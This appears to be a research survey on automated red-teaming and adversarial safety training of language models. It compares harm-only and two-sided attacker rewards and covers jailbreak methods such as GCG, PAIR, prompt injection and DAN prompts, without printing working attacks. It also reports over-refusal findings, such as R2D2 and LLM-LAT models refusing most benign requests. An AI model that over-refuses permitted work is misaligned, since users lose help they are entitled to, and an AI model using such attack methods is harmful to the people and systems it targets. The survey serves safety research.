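# Choosing what an automated red-teamer attacks: harm, helpfulness or both

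## What a red-teamer searches for and why the choice matters

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately write inputs on which a language model might fail, and its developers study the failures. Doing this before a release reveals problems while there is still time to fix them. The failures also make good training data, because a model trained on inputs it once failed on should handle them better. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) covers both uses by defining red-teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. However, this definition counts only harmful outputs as failures. A model can also fail by refusing a reasonable request, and an attacker that looks only for harm won't report that failure.

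### From paid attackers to trained ones

Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, hired 324 crowdworkers to red-team an AI assistant by hand. The workers made 38,961 attempts to get it to misbehave. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. The team used those choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to build two safer versions of the assistant. Roughly 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Human attackers, too, drift toward whatever earns them the most for the least effort. Some of these 50, who were paid by the batch of conversations, settled on a fill-in-the-blank template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, which let them produce many attempts with very little thought.

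Hand-made attacks are slow and expensive, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HarmBench* that they cannot cover the full range of situations a model will meet. By the time of the Anthropic study, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had already given the job to a language model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. In their procedure, one model writes a question, the target model replies, and a classifier labels the reply as harmful or not. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. In the simplest version, they asked the attacking model to continue a list of questions one might ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

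Perez and colleagues then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The reward was based on the classifier's estimate of how likely the chatbot's reply was to be offensive. The most effective attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had rewarded it for asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This repetition occurred despite a training penalty for straying too far from the original model's way of writing. A heavier penalty made the attacks more varied but less effective.

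The choice of detector mattered as much as the training. When the same team checked replies for long runs of words copied from the training data, they found 1,709 leaks. Other detectors found real phone numbers and email addresses. The team points out that a hate speech classifier will not detect misinformation. None of their detectors tested for needless refusals, so the study has no results on those.

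As next steps, they suggested using the failures to repair the target, which they call "blue teaming", or training the attacking model and the target together, so that the target learns from each round of attacks before the next one.

### Two errors, and how fixing one can cause the other

A model that decides whether to answer a request can make a mistake by answering a harmful one or refusing a legitimate one.

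The usual measure of the first error is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that obtain a harmful answer. Lower is safer. Mazeika and colleagues write it as an average. Take N test inputs x₁ to x_N that an attack method has produced to elicit some behavior y, run the target model f on each, and let a classifier c return 1 if the answer exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not:

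ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

The figure therefore describes a model only under a particular attack, as scored by a particular classifier. With the keyword-matching classifiers used in earlier work, changing the length at which experimenters cut off the model's answers could shift the ASR by up to 30%.

The second error is over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. One of its examples is refusing to tell a shop owner which shoplifting methods to look out for. Some people will disagree with that example, since a shoplifter could ask the same thing. Researchers usually report the complement, benign compliance, which is the share of legitimate test prompts that the model answers (higher is better).

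A request that a model should answer can be worded almost the same as one it should refuse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contrasts killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program, with killing a person. A model that has learned to refuse whenever "kill" appears will correctly refuse the request about a person but also refuse the harmless one about Python.

Training could produce a model that refuses harmless requests if every prompt in the training data were an attack. Refusing everything would then earn a perfect score, and so would refusing everything that contains an alarming word, because the data would contain no harmless prompts that the model should answer. Röttger and colleagues suspect that Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, learned to refuse prompts with alarming words because words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during its safety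 training. They could not check this because Meta had not published the data.

Their measurements fit the suspicion. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), Llama 2 refused 38% of their safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part, and it fully complied with none of the unsafe ones. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts but fully answered 64% of the unsafe ones. When the researchers gave the Mistral model a system prompt that stressed safety, its full refusals rose from 23.5% to 87.5% on unsafe prompts and from 0.8% to 9.6% on safe ones.

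Cui and colleagues found the same pattern across 32 models. Models that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This correlation cannot show that safety training caused the refusals of safe prompts, because the models also differ in other ways. *XSTest*'s comparison of one model with and without a system prompt is better evidence, and so is a controlled training experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), where safety training on harmful prompts alone led to exaggerated refusals.

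The trade-off is only a tendency. GPT-4 did well on both halves of *XSTest*, and Cui and colleagues found that newer models mostly over-refuse less than older ones. The two errors also need not be equally serious. Röttger and colleagues explicitly do not equate them, and think some over-refusal is reasonable if it makes a model significantly safer.

It does not seem reasonable to lose helpfulness without noticing. Ganguli and colleagues came close to this. The assistant that their crowdworkers found hardest to attack generated sixteen candidate replies and kept the least harmful ones. The team reported that it tended to be harmless by being evasive. A count of harmful replies alone would have ranked it first. But the team had already seen the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained its scoring model to predict both.

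### One round of training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a system for the kind of joint training that Perez and colleagues had proposed. They describe the system, Self-RedTeam, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

A round starts with a seed prompt, a plain request drawn from a pool that is half harmful and half benign. One harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its benign counterpart asks for a program that reads public ones. The attacker, the model that writes the attacks, should rewrite a harmful seed as a stealthier request with the same intent, and a benign seed as a request that looks suspicious but is still innocent. The defender, the model under attack, sees and answers only the rewritten version.

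Then a judge, in most of their runs a classifier named WildGuard, assigns three labels: whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), who built the classifier, give an example in *WildGuard* of a model asked how to kill a Python process. The model might explain how, or it might reply that it cannot give instructions for acts of violence. Neither reply is harmful, so without the refusal label the judge would pass both and miss the over-refusal.

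The labels determine the rewards. The attacker gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a benign request, and the defender loses the same amount. Training then updates both, so the attacker faces a slightly different defender in the next round. This process, called co-training, can use two separate models or, as in Self-RedTeam, a single model that plays both roles and hides each role's reasoning from the other.

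Liu and colleagues call the benign seeds critical to the design. Without them, the defender would see only attacks and could win every round by refusing.

The attacker's reward largely determines which mistakes the defender can learn from. A harm-only attacker is rewarded only for drawing out harmful answers, so it has no reason to look for legitimate requests that the defender refuses, and the defender gets no practice on them unless they come from somewhere else. A helpfulness-only attacker is rewarded only when the defender fails a legitimate request, so it provides no practice in resisting harmful ones. A two-sided attacker, like the one in Self-RedTeam, can be rewarded for either error. The question is which of these objectives leads to over-refusal, which leaves failures hidden, and which produces a model that is hard to attack and still answers legitimate requests.

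### The test sets

To answer it, researchers need prompts of both kinds, and six collections recur.

HarmBench is a list of behaviors that break laws or widely held norms, from cybercrime to harassment. Researchers test models on plain requests for these behaviors and on versions rewritten by attack methods. *DACE* (2026), a co-training paper, uses 320 plain requests and 1,500 rewritten ones, 100 from each of 15 methods.

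In *Do Anything Now* (DAN), Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users write these prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers combined them with questions from 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. The set measures resistance to the tricks people were sharing in 2023.

WildGuardTest began as a test for classifiers. Three people labeled each request and answer for harm and refusal, and Rao and colleagues graded classifiers against those labels. Co-training papers reuse the harmful requests to test defenders.

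WildJailbreak comes from *WildTeaming at Scale*, which extracted jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and applied them to both harmful and benign requests. The benign requests became adversarial benign prompts, which read like attacks but contain an innocent question. The collection includes 262,000 training examples as well as test prompts. Liu and colleagues took their seeds from the training examples, so a good score on the test prompts is weaker evidence than a good score on prompts from elsewhere.

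XSTest consists of short handwritten safe questions and unsafe counterparts that differ from them as little as possible. Cui and colleagues found in 2024 that a model like Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all the safe questions properly. Their OR-Bench is larger and harder. To build it, they had one language model rewrite toxic requests into safe ones that models might still refuse, and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe.

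| Test set | Contents | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviors (400 text, 110 with images) | ASR |
| DAN | 1,405 jailbreak prompts, combined with forbidden questions | ASR |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 requests with answers, direct and adversarial | ASR on the harmful requests; accuracy of judges |
| WildJailbreak, harmful half | 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts | ASR |
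| WildJailbreak, benign half | 250 adversarial benign prompts | Benign compliance |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts, 200 unsafe | Benign compliance; refusal of unsafe prompts |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 safe prompts, with a hard subset of about 1,000; 600 toxic prompts | Over-refusal; refusal of toxic prompts |

Liu and colleagues measure benign compliance on XSTest and the benign half of WildJailbreak, using only 250 legitimate prompts from each. A single prompt therefore moves a score by 0.4 percentage points, and a change of one or two points may be noise. They also label the WildJailbreak compliance score "ASR" even though higher is better, which makes it easy to misread.

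OR-Bench is more misleading, because its name suggests a test of over-refusal but Liu and colleagues use only its toxic prompts, where refusing is the right answer. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on these prompts. *DACE* also uses them, but describes them as a measure of both over-refusal and safety.

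## The three objectives written as rewards

For a given attacker and defender, let a be the probability that the defender answers a harmful request rewritten by the attacker, and let b be the probability that it refuses a benign request rewritten by the attacker. So a is the attack success rate, and b is one minus benign compliance on attacked requests.

Each objective is then a loss, a number that the defender's training tries to lower:

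- Harm-only loss: a
- Helpfulness-only loss: b
- Combined loss: λa + (1 − λ)b

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a harmful answer counts relative to a needless refusal. An attacker with the same objective tries to raise the same number. *Red-Bandit* (2025) treats red-teaming as a search for the prompt p that maximizes r(T(p)), where T(p) is the target model's reply and r scores how harmful it is. The formula does not include needless refusals, so this is a harm-only attacker.

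### When refusing everything wins

An invented example has three defenders. One refuses every request, one answers every request, and the third usually tells harmful requests from benign ones but sometimes answers a harmful request or refuses a benign one.

| Defender | a | b | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Answers everything | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
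| Discriminates | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.195 |

Harm-only training counts only a, so it favors refusing everything, while helpfulness-only training counts only b and favors answering everything. At λ = 0.5, the discriminating defender easily has the lowest loss. At λ = 0.9, refusing everything again gives the lowest loss, even though needless refusals still count.

Two inequalities give the range in which discrimination wins. It beats refusing everything when

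0.20λ + 0.15(1 − λ) < 1 − λ, which gives λ < 0.85/1.05 ≈ 0.81.

It beats answering everything when

0.20λ + 0.15(1 − λ) < λ, which gives λ > 0.15/0.95 ≈ 0.16.

A combined objective is therefore not enough to prevent collapse (coming to treat every request the same way). For any a and b, the weight must also lie between b/(1 − a + b) and (1 − b)/(1 − b + a).

This range exists whenever a + b is less than 1. A defender that refuses at random, regardless of the request, has a + b equal to 1, so any defender that does better than chance wins at some λ. The range can be very narrow. If a strong attacker pushes a to 0.6 and b to 0.3, discrimination wins only for λ between about 0.43 and 0.54, and at λ = 0.6 the defender would do better to refuse everything. Training does not always reach the behavior that the loss favors. A run that starts from a fairly good model may improve it without ever drifting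 toward refusing everything.

The calculation is a standard one for classifiers. Drummond and Holte (2006), in *Cost Curves*, plotted a classifier's expected cost over every mix of the two classes and every pair of error costs. Slides from the university course Introduction to Machine Learning use the term "operating range" for the region where a classifier beats both trivial ones. The horizontal axis of such a plot combines how common a class is with how costly it is to get that class wrong, and λ does the same. If a share p of the training requests is harmful, a harmful answer costs C_h and a needless refusal costs C_r, then

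λ = pC_h / (pC_h + (1 − p)C_r).

A developer can end up with a λ of 0.9 without choosing it. λ is 0.9 when the penalties are equal and 90% of requests are harmful, and also when the requests are evenly mixed and the penalty for harm is nine times the other penalty.

### The weight inside a real reward

Liu and colleagues' reward implies a λ for the two errors, though they do not write one. The defender earns r_harm for a harmless reply and loses r_harm for a harmful one. It also earns r_refusal for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses r_refusal for answering a harmful request or refusing a benign one.

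On a harmful request, a refusal therefore earns r_harm + r_refusal and a harmful answer loses the same amount, a gap of 2(r_harm + r_refusal). On a benign request, a harmless answer earns r_harm + r_refusal and a refusal earns r_harm − r_refusal, a gap of only 2r_refusal. With an even mix of requests,

λ = (r_harm + r_refusal) / (r_harm + 2r_refusal).

If the two values are equal, λ is 2/3, well inside the range for the invented defender. If r_harm is more than 3.25 times r_refusal, λ exceeds 0.81 and refusing everything becomes the best policy. This λ cannot fall below 1/2, so the reward never puts more weight on needless refusals than on harmful answers.

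*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-part reward and an even mix of requests, so the same formula applies. Its attacker and defender are separate models, and its refusal reward depends on whether the seed was harmful, whereas Liu and colleagues base theirs on the judge's label for the rewritten request.

So far, every answer to a harmful request has counted as harmful. This ignores deflections, which are safe answers that offer related harmless information instead of a flat refusal. Under this reward, a deflection that the judge does not label as a refusal earns r_harm − r_refusal, which is less than a flat refusal earns. Developers who want deflections need to reward them separately.

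### What the attacker earns and what the defender earns

The designer of a red-teaming system has to choose both which failures earn the attacker a reward and which behavior earns the defender one.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) bases both the attacker's and the defender's rewards on harm. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, where 1 is a refusal or safe redirection and 5 is full compliance with the forbidden request. The attacker receives (score − 1)/4 and the defender receives 1 minus that amount, so a refusal always earns the defender the full reward. *CHASE* (2026) also trains its defender only on harmful prompts, with a bonus for refusals that give reasons or point the user toward something constructive. It protects helpfulness outside the reward, by freezing the original model's weights and training a small add-on.

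Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, make the two choices differently. Their attacker, built at OpenAI, specializes in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads while it works, such as a web page. The attacker earns a reward only for a valid failure, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and also finishing the user's task, so refusing everything is not enough.

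| Attacker earns a reward for | Defender earns a reward for | Easy way out for the defender | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Avoiding harm | Refuse everything | *Be Your Own Red Teamer* |
| Harmful answers or security failures | Avoiding them and doing legitimate tasks | None, if the weights are in range | Wallace and colleagues |
| Refusals of benign requests | Answering | Answer everything | – |
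| Both kinds of failure | Avoiding both | None, if the weights are in range | Liu and colleagues; Wen and colleagues |

The defender's reward determines whether it can refuse everything without penalty. But penalizing needless refusals has little effect if the attacker's prompts rarely provoke them.

Suppose the hypothetical discriminating defender refuses 15% of benign requests under attack but only 2% of plain ones. With a harm-only attacker, most of the benign requests it receives are plain, so at λ = 0.5 its training loss is 0.11 instead of 0.175.

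### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum games

The core rewards used by Liu and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues are zero-sum, meaning one player gains exactly what the other loses. Those used by Wallace and colleagues typically aren't, because their defender can resist an attack but then fail to finish its task. In that case the attacker has failed and the defender hasn't fully succeeded either.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training should not be zero-sum. In its system, AdvGame, a judge compares two replies and picks the more compliant one for a benign seed or the better deflection for a harmful seed. If the attacker earned the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win with uninformative attacks that make the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection.

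The solution is to swap the two standards instead of reversing them. The attacker is rewarded for getting a compliant answer on a harmful seed and a deflection on a benign one. Gibberish scores badly under either standard, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, which is the confusion that matters in practice.

This objection applies only partly to Liu and colleagues' reward. Suppose their judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, and r_harm equals r_refusal. If the defender answers a harmful request with gibberish, both players then get zero reward, which is better for the attacker than a refusal but worse than a harmful answer. On a benign request, gibberish gets the defender the maximum reward, so the attacker has no reason to provoke it, but the defender has no reason to answer well. Liu and colleagues report that training on the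 game reward alone can make open-ended conversation worse, and they can mix in ordinary training on helpful answers to prevent this.

### Equilibrium in a harm-only game

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The definition doesn't require the result to be good for anyone else.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show this for a harm-only game in *Reflections and Fragments*. The defender gets −1 if a conversation with a malicious user ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the opposite. They assume that a conversation is never harmful if the defender refuses every request. A defender that always refuses therefore gets 0, the highest possible score, whatever the attacker writes. The attacker also gets 0 and can't gain by changing its strategy. Always refusing is therefore an equilibrium strategy,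 even though it gives no help to users with legitimate requests.

They propose considering only defenders that never fail and choosing the one that is most helpful in the worst benign case. In the notation above, this means making b as small as possible while keeping a at 0. The rule is attractive if some defender is both perfectly safe and useful. In the invented example there isn't one. The discriminating defender has a = 0.20, so the rule picks the defender that refuses everything. A developer in that position would have to allow some small a.

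### The two safety theorems

Liu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of their zero-sum game is safe. Each reply gets a score r, which is −1 if the reply is unsafe and from 0 to 1 if it is safe. A plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but not very good.

**Theorem 1 (Self-RedTeam).** If the attacker and defender are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt y has r ≥ 0.

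The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some prompt still gets an unsafe reply from the equilibrium defender.
2. An attacker that sent only this prompt would hold the defender to an average score of −1.
3. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, so the defender's average at equilibrium is also −1.
4. But the defender could switch to refusing everything and score at least 0. It would gain by switching, so the pair was not at equilibrium.

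Wen and colleagues point out that when the defender's replies are random, as a language model's usually are, the theorem guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. For example, on a prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender might give an excellent reply (+1) half the time and an unsafe one (−1) the other half, which averages to 0. If the defender also averages 0 on the prompts that the attacker does send, the attacker gains nothing by switching to this one, and the pair can still be a Nash equilibrium.

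They close the gap by using a stricter equilibrium, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. In this model, the attacker writes a prompt and the defender then replies to it. The defender must give the best available reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The attacker's strategy must be its best one against such a defender.

**Theorem 3.2 (MAGIC).** If every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0, then at any subgame-perfect equilibrium, every reply the defender gives with positive probability scores at least 0.

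A defender that maximizes its expected score gives only replies with the highest score available. The fallback scores at least 0, so these replies do too.

This guarantee is stronger, but it assumes that the defender always picks the best-scoring reply. Such a defender will never pick a reply with a negative score if a better one is available, so the proof doesn't need the attacker's half of the equilibrium. It is hard to train a model that picks the best-scoring reply on every prompt, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. They approximate it by training each model in turn while the other stays fixed.

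Real training departs from the ideal in another way. All three co-training systems (Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame) penalize a model for moving too far from a reference version. Paulus and colleagues give the best defender under such a penalty:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's chance of giving reply y to prompt x, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model has any chance of giving an unsafe reply, the trained model does too. With the paper's β of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between a safe and an unsafe reply cuts the odds of the unsafe one by a factor of about 22,000. The chance of an unsafe reply is still above zero, whereas under Theorem 3.2 it should be exactly zero.

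### Why the theorems do not guarantee helpfulness

Both theorems give the defender's score a lower bound of 0, and a defender that refuses everything meets that bound. Both proofs depend on this, because they use refusal to show that a safe option always exists.

Whether refusing everything is also an equilibrium depends on the reward. If a helpful answer scores more than a refusal, and the defender can tell that a request is benign, then refusing that request is not its best reply, so refusing everything is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The helpfulness comes from the reward and the defender's ability to tell requests apart, not from the theorems.

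A two-sided attacker tries to defeat that ability. Suppose the defender sees a prompt that came from a harmful seed with probability q. Answering has an expected penalty of qC_h and refusing has an expected penalty of (1 − q)C_r, so the defender should refuse whenever q is greater than C_r/(C_h + C_r). Under the reward in *MAGIC*, with r_harm equal to r_refusal, the penalty for a harmful answer is twice that for a needless refusal, so the threshold is 1/3. If an attacker could make harmful and benign requests look the same, q would be 1/2 for all of them and the defender's best reply would be to refuse every one, which would satisfy the theorem but help nobody. An attacker that keeps the intent of its seeds should find it hard to make the requests look identical, since some of the intent has to show in the wording.

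The theorems also treat any score of 0 or more as safe, which is correct for the actual rewards only if r_harm is larger than r_refusal. Otherwise a harmful reply to a request labeled benign scores r_refusal − r_harm, which is 0 or more, so it counts as safe. This can matter when an attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels it benign. For the invented defender, r_harm should therefore be larger than r_refusal, but less than 3.25 times as large so that refusing everything doesn't become the better strategy.

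### What the added rewards do to the guarantee

Self-RedTeam also has two rewards that are not zero-sum. Both players earn one for following a required format, and the attacker earns the other for faithfulness, meaning its rewrite stays harmful or benign like its seed. Theorem 1 covers only the zero-sum part, so its result could in principle fail to hold when these rewards are added.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the additions as limits on which strategies are allowed, so the payoff stays zero-sum. Both players must follow their formats. The attacker must also remain able to write benign prompts, and the defender, in their example, must not refuse benign queries. They argue that Theorem 1 then applies unchanged to the restricted game. Since nobody can enforce such limits exactly on a neural network, the training uses penalties for breaking them. As the penalties grow, the penalized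 game approaches the restricted one, and with large but finite penalties the error stays bounded.

This works for the format rule, because a defender can refuse everything in the correct format. It does not work as written for the rule against refusing benign queries, because step 4 of the proof has the defender switch to refusing everything, which the rule forbids. Repairing the proof would require assuming that some allowed defender is safe on every prompt while still answering the benign ones. That is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a refusal, and close to assuming that the problem has a solution.

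The system they trained avoids this difficulty. Its penalties cover only format and faithfulness, while needless refusals count in the zero-sum payoff. The defender can still refuse everything, and the proof can still use this as a fallback as long as r_harm is at least as large as r_refusal. The drawback is that nothing forbids over-refusal. It only lowers the defender's score, by an amount that depends on r_refusal and on how many benign requests the defender sees. Liu and colleagues also state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one.

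## Attacking harm alone, with little to protect helpfulness

Harm-only adversarial training is a loop:

1. Collect harmful goals, and pair each with an answer that the defender should never give.
2. Search for an input that makes the current defender likely to give that answer.
3. Train the defender to refuse that input.
4. Go back to step 2 with the updated defender.

When the red-teamer attacks only harm, no step involves a legitimate request. Developers know this is a problem, so all the systems below add some protection for helpfulness, usually by training on ordinary conversations alongside the attacks. This was sometimes enough, but in one case the trained model answered only one of 250 safe prompts.

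Step 3 typically uses two losses. Let f(s | x) be the probability that the defender gives reply s to the attacked prompt x, let r be a refusal, and let t be the forbidden answer:

- Toward loss: −log f(r | x)
- Away loss: −log(1 − f(t | x))

The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the away loss falls as the forbidden answer becomes less likely.

### Why broad refusal is the cheapest solution

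A defender that gives the refusal r to every prompt brings both losses to zero. Adding ordinary conversations gives that policy a high loss, because the defender must also reproduce helpful answers. But refusing everything that looks like the attacks can still add little loss.

In an invented batch of 100 harmful prompts and 700 ordinary ones, all the harmful prompts and 7 of the ordinary ones are short commands. A defender that refuses every short command makes 7 mistakes. A defender that judges intent but is fooled by 10% of the harmful prompts makes 10. The crude rule scores better, and it is probably easier to learn, since the form of a sentence is easier to detect than its purpose. But if short commands make up a third of real users' requests, the rule refuses a third of those requests.

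Many attacks make this worse by adding text to a harmful request without changing its wording, so that same wording appears in every training example.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that harmless cues in harmful prompts can come to trigger refusals. Röttger and colleagues suspected something similar of words like "killing" in Llama 2's training. Xue, Qi and colleagues account for these "refusal triggers" during fine-tuning and report a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering benign requests than earlier methods achieved.

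### R2D2

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published an early successful version of the loop, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), together with HarmBench. Its attacker, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until the forbidden answer becomes likely.

GCG takes about 20 minutes on a data-center GPU to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to run from scratch at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each step it takes a few from the pool, improves them with five rounds of GCG, and trains the defender on the results. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The toward loss always uses the same refusal sentence as its target. A third loss trains the model on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary instructional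 conversations.

The team applied this to Mistral 7B, a model without chat training, and got an ASR of 5.9% under GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later reported an ASR for the R2D2 model of 7.8% under GCG and 59.9% under PAIR.

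Mazeika's team checked helpfulness with MT-Bench, which grades conversational answers out of 10. R2D2 scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5, and the team concluded that the training had preserved general performance. Zou's team also measured 6.00 for R2D2, but 7.60 for the same version of Mistral 7B Instruct, so the loss may have been closer to 1.6 points than to 0.5.

### The refusals that the usual tests missed

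Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found a larger loss of helpfulness. Researchers usually test a model's safety with its chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. But they usually run knowledge tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, without the template. A model can then refuse most requests in chat and still score well on the exam. ARC, another common test, only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so it cannot detect refusals.

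Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7 on MMLU, and Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base, scored 60.3. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions and Zephyr refused none.

The team also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones, such as asking for a story or a cake recipe. Zephyr answered all 40, while R2D2 answered only 17 (42.5%).

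The template is only part of the explanation, because MT-Bench uses it too and did not reveal the problem. The wording of requests also contributed. HarmBench's harmful behaviors are mostly blunt commands, and R2D2 had learned to refuse blunt commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please". According to Xhonneux and colleagues, politeness also got some harmful requests answered, although their measurements support this less clearly. R2D2's ASR on politely worded HarmBench behaviors was 12.5%, well below Zephyr's 52.5%.

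The 42.5% figure comes from a small test that the team designed to expose this fault, so it does not measure how often R2D2 would refuse ordinary users. Zou and colleagues give a better idea of that with 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. R2D2 refused 10.6% of them, which is still about five times the 2.0% that Mistral 7B Instruct refused.

Xhonneux's team counted 224 ordinary examples in each R2D2 training batch of 256, or seven for every attack, so a shortage of ordinary data does not explain the result. It probably mattered more that few of those examples resembled the attacks.

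### CAT and CAPO

The same paper proposes two methods whose whole training run needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. Both attack the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens. The attacker changes these numbers, within a fixed limit, to make the forbidden answer more likely. The search takes only ten steps, but the result need not match any real text.

CAT trains on these attacks and on UltraChat, again with seven ordinary examples per attack. In early experiments, the away loss tended to dominate, and models stopped answering benign requests when it was pushed too far. The toward loss caused similar problems, so the team set a cutoff for each loss, beyond which further improvement counts for almost nothing.

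CAPO uses no ordinary data. Its loss compares how much more likely the refusal has become, relative to the forbidden answer, than it was in the original model:

(h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the change in the log-odds of refusing, and β sets its target value, 1/(2β). The loss is lowest at that target and rises beyond it, which limits how far training pushes the model toward refusing harmful prompts. But the loss doesn't directly test how the model responds to benign prompts.

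Results on the 40 harmless requests varied by model. Gemma 2B answered all of them after either method. Phi-3 Mini went from answering 97.5% to 65% with CAT, but only to 90% with CAPO. Mistral 7B still answered 100% after CAT but only about 64% after CAPO. A model could also do well on this test and still refuse many other questions. The CAT version of Zephyr answered nearly all 40 requests but refused 217 MMLU questions, not far short of R2D2's 308.

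### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. Later papers call this method LLM-LAT. In the jailbreak experiments, the attacker changes activations at four layers to make a harmful answer more likely, and the defender learns to refuse anyway. The idea is that deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so resistance learned there should carry over to attacks with very different wording.

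Liu and colleagues found that this method, unlike Self-RedTeam, caused severe over-refusal. Compliance on XSTest's 250 safe prompts fell from 0.924 to 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.948 to 0.552 for Qwen2.5 7B. With Self-RedTeam, compliance was 0.948 for Llama and 0.964 for Qwen.

LLM-LAT cut the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench prompts rewritten by attack methods from 0.259 to 0.023 for Llama and from 0.278 to 0.025 for Qwen. Self-RedTeam's ASR was higher on both models, so an evaluation that used only harmful prompts would have favored LLM-LAT.

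A general test of helpfulness would not have revealed the problem on Qwen either. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, fell only from 35.04% to 32.22%, while its XSTest compliance nearly halved. The damage was obvious on Llama, whose win rate fell from 24.74% to 9.68%.

But the Llama model still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts, and Qwen answered 88.4%. It is odd for a model to refuse nearly every short, safe question but answer most of the long, suspicious-looking ones. This may be because XSTest's short, direct prompts looked more like the harmful training prompts, as R2D2's blunt commands did.

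In the original paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report almost no over-refusal. They asked GPT-4 to write benign requests in the style of their harmful ones, and compliance with these fell from 0.976 to 0.962 on Llama 2 7B and from 1.000 to 0.998 on Llama 3 8B. They identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed refusals worded differently. To protect helpfulness, they alternated the attacks with training on UltraChat for Llama 2, and penalized Llama 3 for changing its predictions on UltraChat. They found that the penalty generally worked better.

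They also warn that the method is hard to tune, and that the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size matters. Liu and colleagues say that the method is sensitive to such details, but the appendix reporting their comparison gives none of these settings for LLM-LAT.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, the method from Zou and colleagues, train a model without searching for attacks. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful texts away from those of the original model until the two are unrelated, while keeping its activations on a "retain set" of harmless texts close to the original. If an attacker then gets the model to start a harmful answer, the model should break off or produce nonsense. Because the method targets the harmful answer rather than the prompt, it doesn't need to anticipate particular attacks.

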